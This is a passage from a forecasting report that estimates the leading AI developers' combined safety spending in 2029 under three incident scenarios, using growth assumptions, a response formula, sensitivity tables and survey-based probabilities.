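Several differences suggest that AI developers will respond less than breached firms do. The forecast still keeps the 25% increase after a salient incident, with its range of 10% to 100%, because OpenAI's response already reflects these pressures. OpenAI expanded its monitoring even though outsiders bore most of the harm, customers stayed and rivals were racing it. The forecast also keeps a lasting share of 40% and a half-life of two years, because the reasons to raise persistence are no better supported than those to lower it.

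Only spillover changes. At the new ratio of 25%, each rival would spend about 6% more after a salient incident. With five equal-sized developers, total industry spending would rise by 10% instead of 8%.

In the table, "measured" means a study found the effect in another setting, "inferred" means the effect follows from facts about AI incidents or comparable industries, and "judged" means only reasoning supports it.

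| Difference from a breach | Direction of the effect | Change to the forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear more of the harm | Lowers response size | None | Measured, in people's stated plans |
| Customers rarely leave | Lowers response size | None | Inferred |
| Disclosure is mostly voluntary | Fewer salient incidents, perhaps lower spillover | None | Inferred |
| There are few developers, with similar methods | Raises spillover | From 15% to 25% (range zero to 50%) | Direction inferred, size judged |
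| Developers race to release first | Lowers response size slightly, shortens pauses | None | Judged |
| Some safety work improves the product | Raises persistence | None | Judged |
| No complete fix is for sale | Lowers first-year response, raises persistence | None | Judged |
| The worst case may allow no second try | Unclear after a limited incident | None | Judged |
| A near miss looks harmless | Almost no response | Not counted as a salient incident | Measured, in airline safety |

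## Forecasting AI safety spending with and without another salient incident

AI developers have already had one salient incident, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so any forecast has to include their response to it. Here, "without an incident" means without another one. The figures below are this report's forecast of the leading developers' combined spending on AI safety in 2029. Nobody else appears to have published one.

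### Three cases to the end of 2029

In the first of three cases, no further salient incident occurs. In the second, one occurs but does limited damage, as the attack on Hugging Face did. In the third, an incident kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage.

The third case uses the same threshold as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of forecasters, so that their estimate of how likely such an event is can be used here. The drawback is that an incident that killed ten people would fall under the second case, although developers would probably respond more strongly than the figures for that case suggest.

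The calculation assumes that the further incident happens in January 2028, about a third of the way from now to the end of 2029, and that the extra spending peaks six months later. An incident in December 2029 would add almost nothing to that year's total.

### The formula

For one developer and one incident, the formula from the first section can be written as:

spending(t) = baseline(t) × [1 + a(p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h))]

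Here a is the response size, p the lasting share and h the half-life in years.

Suppose baseline spending starts at 1.0 and doubles every year, reaching 8.0 after three years. An incident at the start raises spending 50% above baseline (a = 0.5). Of that increase, 40% is permanent (p = 0.4) and the rest halves every year (h = 1). After three years, 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅛ = 47.5% of the percentage increase remains, so spending is 9.9, about 24% above baseline. If the baseline grows by 60% a year instead, spending reaches 4.1 without an incident and 5.1 with one.

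In this example, the growth rate affects the forecast more than the incident does. Ignoring the incident makes the forecast a fifth too low, while assuming that spending doubles each year when it actually grows 60% makes the forecast almost twice as high as it should be. Raising the growth rate from 100% to 115% a year would have the same effect on third-year spending as the incident.

The actual forecast needs three changes to the formula. The clock for fading starts when the extra spending peaks, while the clock for the baseline starts in mid-2026. Rivals respond too, so for the whole industry a becomes

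a × [s + (1 − s) × k]

where s is the affected developer's share of the industry's safety spending and k is the spillover ratio. With five equal developers and the middle inputs below, this gives the 10% rise found earlier.

A new binding rule needs its own term because its effect does not fade while authorities enforce it. From the date it takes effect, it adds

baseline(t) × chance of the rule × increase the rule causes

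### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending, mid-2026 | $0.4bn | $2bn | $8bn | What AI developers spend on safety now |
| Baseline growth per year | 20% | 60% | 150% | What AI developers spend on safety now |
| Response at the affected developer | 10% | 25% | 100% | What changed after the AI incidents of 2026 |
| Spillover ratio | 0% | 25% | 50% | How far AI incidents resemble security breaches |
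| Lasting share | 10% | 40% | 80% | How long the extra spending lasts |
| Half-life of the rest | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years | How long the extra spending lasts |
| Chance of a binding rule | 5% | 25% | 50% | Which rules follow breaches, and what they do to spending |
| Increase from a rule with large fines | 0% | 10% | 20% | Which rules follow breaches, and what they do to spending |

Given the usual two-year lag, a rule prompted by the 2026 incidents would take effect around mid-2028. A 25% chance of a 10% increase in spending gives an expected increase of 2.5% of baseline, though the actual increase in 2029 will be about $0.8 billion if the rule exists and zero if it doesn't. A rule prompted by an incident in January 2028 would take effect in 2030, too late to count in the 2029 forecast.

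No study of breaches covers anything like the third case, so its inputs are judgements. The forecast uses the high figures for the response, the spillover and the rule, so the affected developer doubles its safety spending and the industry's total rises by 60%. It also assumes a rule takes effect within a year, since Congress already has drafts. The expected effect of that rule is 50% × 20% = 10%. This replaces the 2.5% instead of adding to it, because a disaster would probably speed up the same law.

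### How fast research budgets may grow

Anthropic's accounts support the starting estimate for the first half of 2026. R&D World puts the company's research and development spending for those six months at $9.74 billion, close to the $10 billion assumed earlier. However, figures from the research firm Sacra imply a different mix of spending, with computing costing about $9 billion rather than $12 billion.

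The third quarter fits the estimate less well. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. That is more than the company spent in the whole first half. If research took the same share of costs as before, it came to about $10 billion in three months, and a 5% safety share would be $2 billion a year at Anthropic alone.

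Part of the jump was not research. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the quarter included $2 billion for matching employees' donations and $5 billion for computing power rented at short notice, some of which presumably served customers. Safety teams also can't double in a quarter. The forecast keeps the $2 billion starting level for all developers, but it is more likely to be too low than too high.

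Revenue has grown even faster than most people expected. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5 times, to a yearly rate of $105 billion. Anthropic projected sales of at most $18 billion for 2026, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*, but made $33 billion in the first nine months. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's building plans that money to pay for computing power is also unlikely to run short soon.

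There are also good reasons to expect slower growth before 2029. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, though even 47% a quarter is almost a fivefold rise in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that developers can keep growing for a few years by taking a bigger share of the world's computing power, but that further growth would then require an economic transformation. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases, mostly computing power, over about two decades. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion a year, barely more than it was already spending on computing in the third quarter. But the purchases may not be spread evenly, and new contracts could add to them.

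As another check, Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* puts global AI spending at $340 billion in 2025 and forecasts growth just above 30% a year through 2028. At 30%, spending would reach about $750 billion in 2028. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled every year from $105 billion, it would reach $420 billion by August 2028, more than half of that total, which also includes devices and consultants. Either the two companies' growth slows or the Oxford forecast is too low. Anthropic has exceeded its own projections, so it is quite possible that the forecast is too low.

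The middle forecast assumes that research budgets double every year on average and that safety's share of them falls by a fifth each year. Safety spending is then multiplied by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each year, which is 60% growth. Most of the growth in research budgets may come early. A budget that triples, then grows by 80%, then by 50% is about eight times as large after three years, as it would be if it had doubled every year.

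In the low forecast, research budgets grow by 50% a year and safety's share of them falls by 20% a year, so safety spending grows by 20% a year. In the high forecast, budgets grow by 150% a year and the share stays constant, so safety spending also grows by 150%. The size of the fall in the low forecast is a guess, but one reason to expect a fall is that safety depends more on staff than other AI research does. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that DeepMind's workforce was growing by only 40% a year, far slower than the leading developers' spending on computing.

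### The forecast for 2029

The low and high columns change only the growth rates. All the other inputs stay at their middle values for each case.

| Industry safety spending in 2029 | Low growth | Middle | High growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further salient incident | $3.8bn | $8.9bn | $34bn |
| One with limited damage | $4.1bn | $9.6bn | $37bn |
| One with deaths or very large losses | $5.7bn | $13.6bn | $52bn |

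The middle figure for the first case starts from a baseline of $8.2 billion ($2 billion × 1.6³). By mid-2029, the response to the 2026 incidents has faded from 10% to 6.5% of baseline. The possible rule adds another 2.5%, bringing the total to $8.9 billion.

A further incident with limited damage adds 8.2% of baseline by then, or about $0.7 billion, the same as raising growth from 60% to 64% with no incident. The severe case adds $4.7 billion, the same as raising growth from 60% to 84%. So a disaster would noticeably increase the budget, but the effect of another incident like July's would be hard to distinguish from error in the growth forecast.

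The next table shows safety's share of research and development spending at a developer that started at 5%, the estimate for Anthropic. Most other developers probably started lower.

| Safety share of research and development in 2029 | Low growth | Middle | High growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further salient incident | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| One with limited damage | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| One with deaths or very large losses | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

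Safety's share of research budgets is the same in the low and middle forecasts because both assume the same yearly fall. In the middle forecast, the share stays below its 2026 level even after a disaster, because research budgets grow eightfold while safety spending grows less than sevenfold.

The dollar forecast for the severe case assumes that the disaster does not slow research. If governments forced a developer to halve its research budget, the developer could cut safety spending by a quarter and safety's share of the budget would still rise by half. The forecast would then be much too high, which is the main reason to trust it less than the other two.

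### Which inputs matter most

The middle forecast for an incident with limited damage is $9.6 billion, and the table shows how much it changes when one input is varied at a time. The response, spillover and persistence rows change the figures for both the 2026 incidents and the new one.

| Input changed | Range tried | Forecast for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | $0.4bn to $8bn | $1.9bn to $38bn |
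| Baseline growth | 20% to 150% | $4.1bn to $37bn |
| Response size | 10% to 100% | $8.9bn to $13.2bn |
| New rule | None, or one that adds 20% | $9.4bn to $11.0bn |
| Spillover ratio | 0% to 50% | $9.0bn to $10.2bn |
| Persistence | 10% lasting and 6 months, to 80% and 4 years | $8.8bn to $10.0bn |

The two inputs unrelated to incidents affect the forecast most. Better research on persistence would hardly improve the 2029 forecast, but an audited figure for what one large developer spends on safety would improve it a lot.

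Both the 2026 level of spending and its growth since then are uncertain. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the truth and the two errors are independent, the 80% range for 2029 spending without a further incident is roughly $1.4 billion to $61 billion. For most purposes it is safer to forecast a multiple of the 2026 level, which doesn't depend on the estimate of that level. Without a further incident, 2029 spending would be 4.5 times the 2026 level (range 1.9 to 17).

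### How likely each case is

In the Forecasting Research Institute survey of May and June 2026, the median expert estimated a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that reaches the severe threshold by 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) estimated 70%, and the general public 35%. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031.

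Multiplying the two answers gives 16% to 18% by 2031, or about 10% for the three years from 2027 to 2029 if the risk is constant. Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, and the risk is probably lower in the early years. The survey also took place before the July attack. Some of these events might not change developers' budgets, for instance if an army's own AI system fails.

Other published estimates are far higher. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 surveyed experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the total, and the definition of catastrophe includes "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" that may never appear as a single event. Still, the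 gap between 85% and 16% is too wide for both groups to be right if they were estimating roughly the same thing. The lower figure is more useful here because the question is about one event with a countable result.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* collects prediction markets on the subject, one of which gave a 44% chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070. The post compares this market with others on earlier dates and concludes that forecasters expect much of the danger after 2030, so these odds are of little use for predicting 2029.

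There seems to be no published forecast for incidents with limited damage. If salient incidents come once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in three years is 78%, but one clear case in 2026 is weak evidence for that rate. The probabilities used here are therefore judgements: 20% for no further salient incident, 70% for one or more with limited damage, and 10% for a severe one. The weighted average for AI safety spending in 2029 is $9.9 billion, counting only one incident in each scenario that includes any.

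### Published forecasts of spending and regulation

Gartner's forecast for AI security products implies 71% growth from 2026 to 2027, close to the 60% assumed here. But spending on those products doesn't count as AI safety spending, so the forecast mildly supports fast growth and isn't evidence about developers' budgets.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The forecast here is only a 25% chance of a new binding rule by mid-2029. These forecasts are compatible because a government can block a model using powers it already has. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the legal powers that took effect in the EU in August 2026.

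An order like this also need not change safety budgets much. On 12 June the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The survey did not count this as a restricted release because the models were already released. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a White House framework that would give officials up to 30 days to review advanced models before wider release. The main cost of a 30-day wait would be lost sales, which do not count as safety spending.

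### Common mistakes

In the middle forecast, safety spending rises from $2 billion in 2026 to $3.5 billion in 2027. Only about $0.3 billion of that $1.5 billion increase would be a response to the July attack. The rest would come from the existing trend, so comparing the two years would overstate the attack's effect.

A developer's own policy can raise safety spending at the same time. Anthropic told investors in November that it may "imminently" reach its policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. If Anthropic's safety budget jumps in 2027, that threshold will be as plausible a cause as anything that happened in July.

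Pledges are a poor measure of spending because companies announce them all at once and spend them slowly, if at all. A promise of $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year. If the developer had already planned to spend $150 million a year, the promise adds $50 million a year. OpenAI abandoned its promise of a fifth of its computing power, which is a reason to count money only after a developer has spent it.

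Changing the definition of safety spending midway can create a large apparent increase. If a forecaster started counting protection against model theft in the second year, the safety share of the hypothetical developer described earlier would rise from 5% to 8%, a 60% increase, without any new work.

Safety's share of spending is just as easy to change by choosing a different denominator. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Safety work costing $300 million would equal 6% of the total but 60% of the spending on final training.

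Anthropic's donation matching could also be mistaken for developers' safety spending. The $2 billion charge for one quarter is as large as the assumed yearly safety spending of all developers. If a tenth of it reached AI safety charities, that $200 million would count as donors' spending, which the forecast leaves out.

### Observations that would show the forecast wrong

Safety's share of computing power is the best thing to watch. Anthropic published its method for measuring this share, and Wheatley reports that it did so partly to let other developers use the method. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to check the figures. Multiplying the share by the company's research and development spending gives a rough estimate of annual safety spending, as long as the definition stays the same and the measurement covers more than one week.

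| Date | Observation | The forecast expects | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents | It still covers all internal tool use | OpenAI has dropped most of it without a replacement |
| September 2028 | Anthropic's safety share × its research budget, compared with 2026 | About 2.6 times as much | Less than 1.4 times or more than 6.3 times |
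| July 2029 | A new binding rule prompted by the 2026 incidents | A 25% chance | A rule in force by mid-2027 would mean the two-year lag is too long |
| A year after any further salient incident | Safety spending at the affected developer, compared with its earlier trend | 25% more | Less than 10% more, or more than double |
| Early 2030 | Industry safety spending in 2029, compared with 2026, if no further incident happens | 4.5 times as much | Less than 1.9 times or more than 17 times |

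The forecast gives a 75% chance that no rule will have passed by July 2029, so that outcome would be only weak evidence of its accuracy. Spending after another incident would be a more informative test, especially if the affected developer's rivals also publish figures. Rivals should spend about 6% more than their own trends predict. If their increase matches the affected developer's, the forecast's spillover ratio is far too low.

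Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together. Its safety share could then double just because the company did less other research.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body required its members to report safety spending under one definition, forecasters could replace the $2 billion starting estimate, the largest source of error in the forecast, with a reported figure. The body's launch alone would not be evidence of higher spending.
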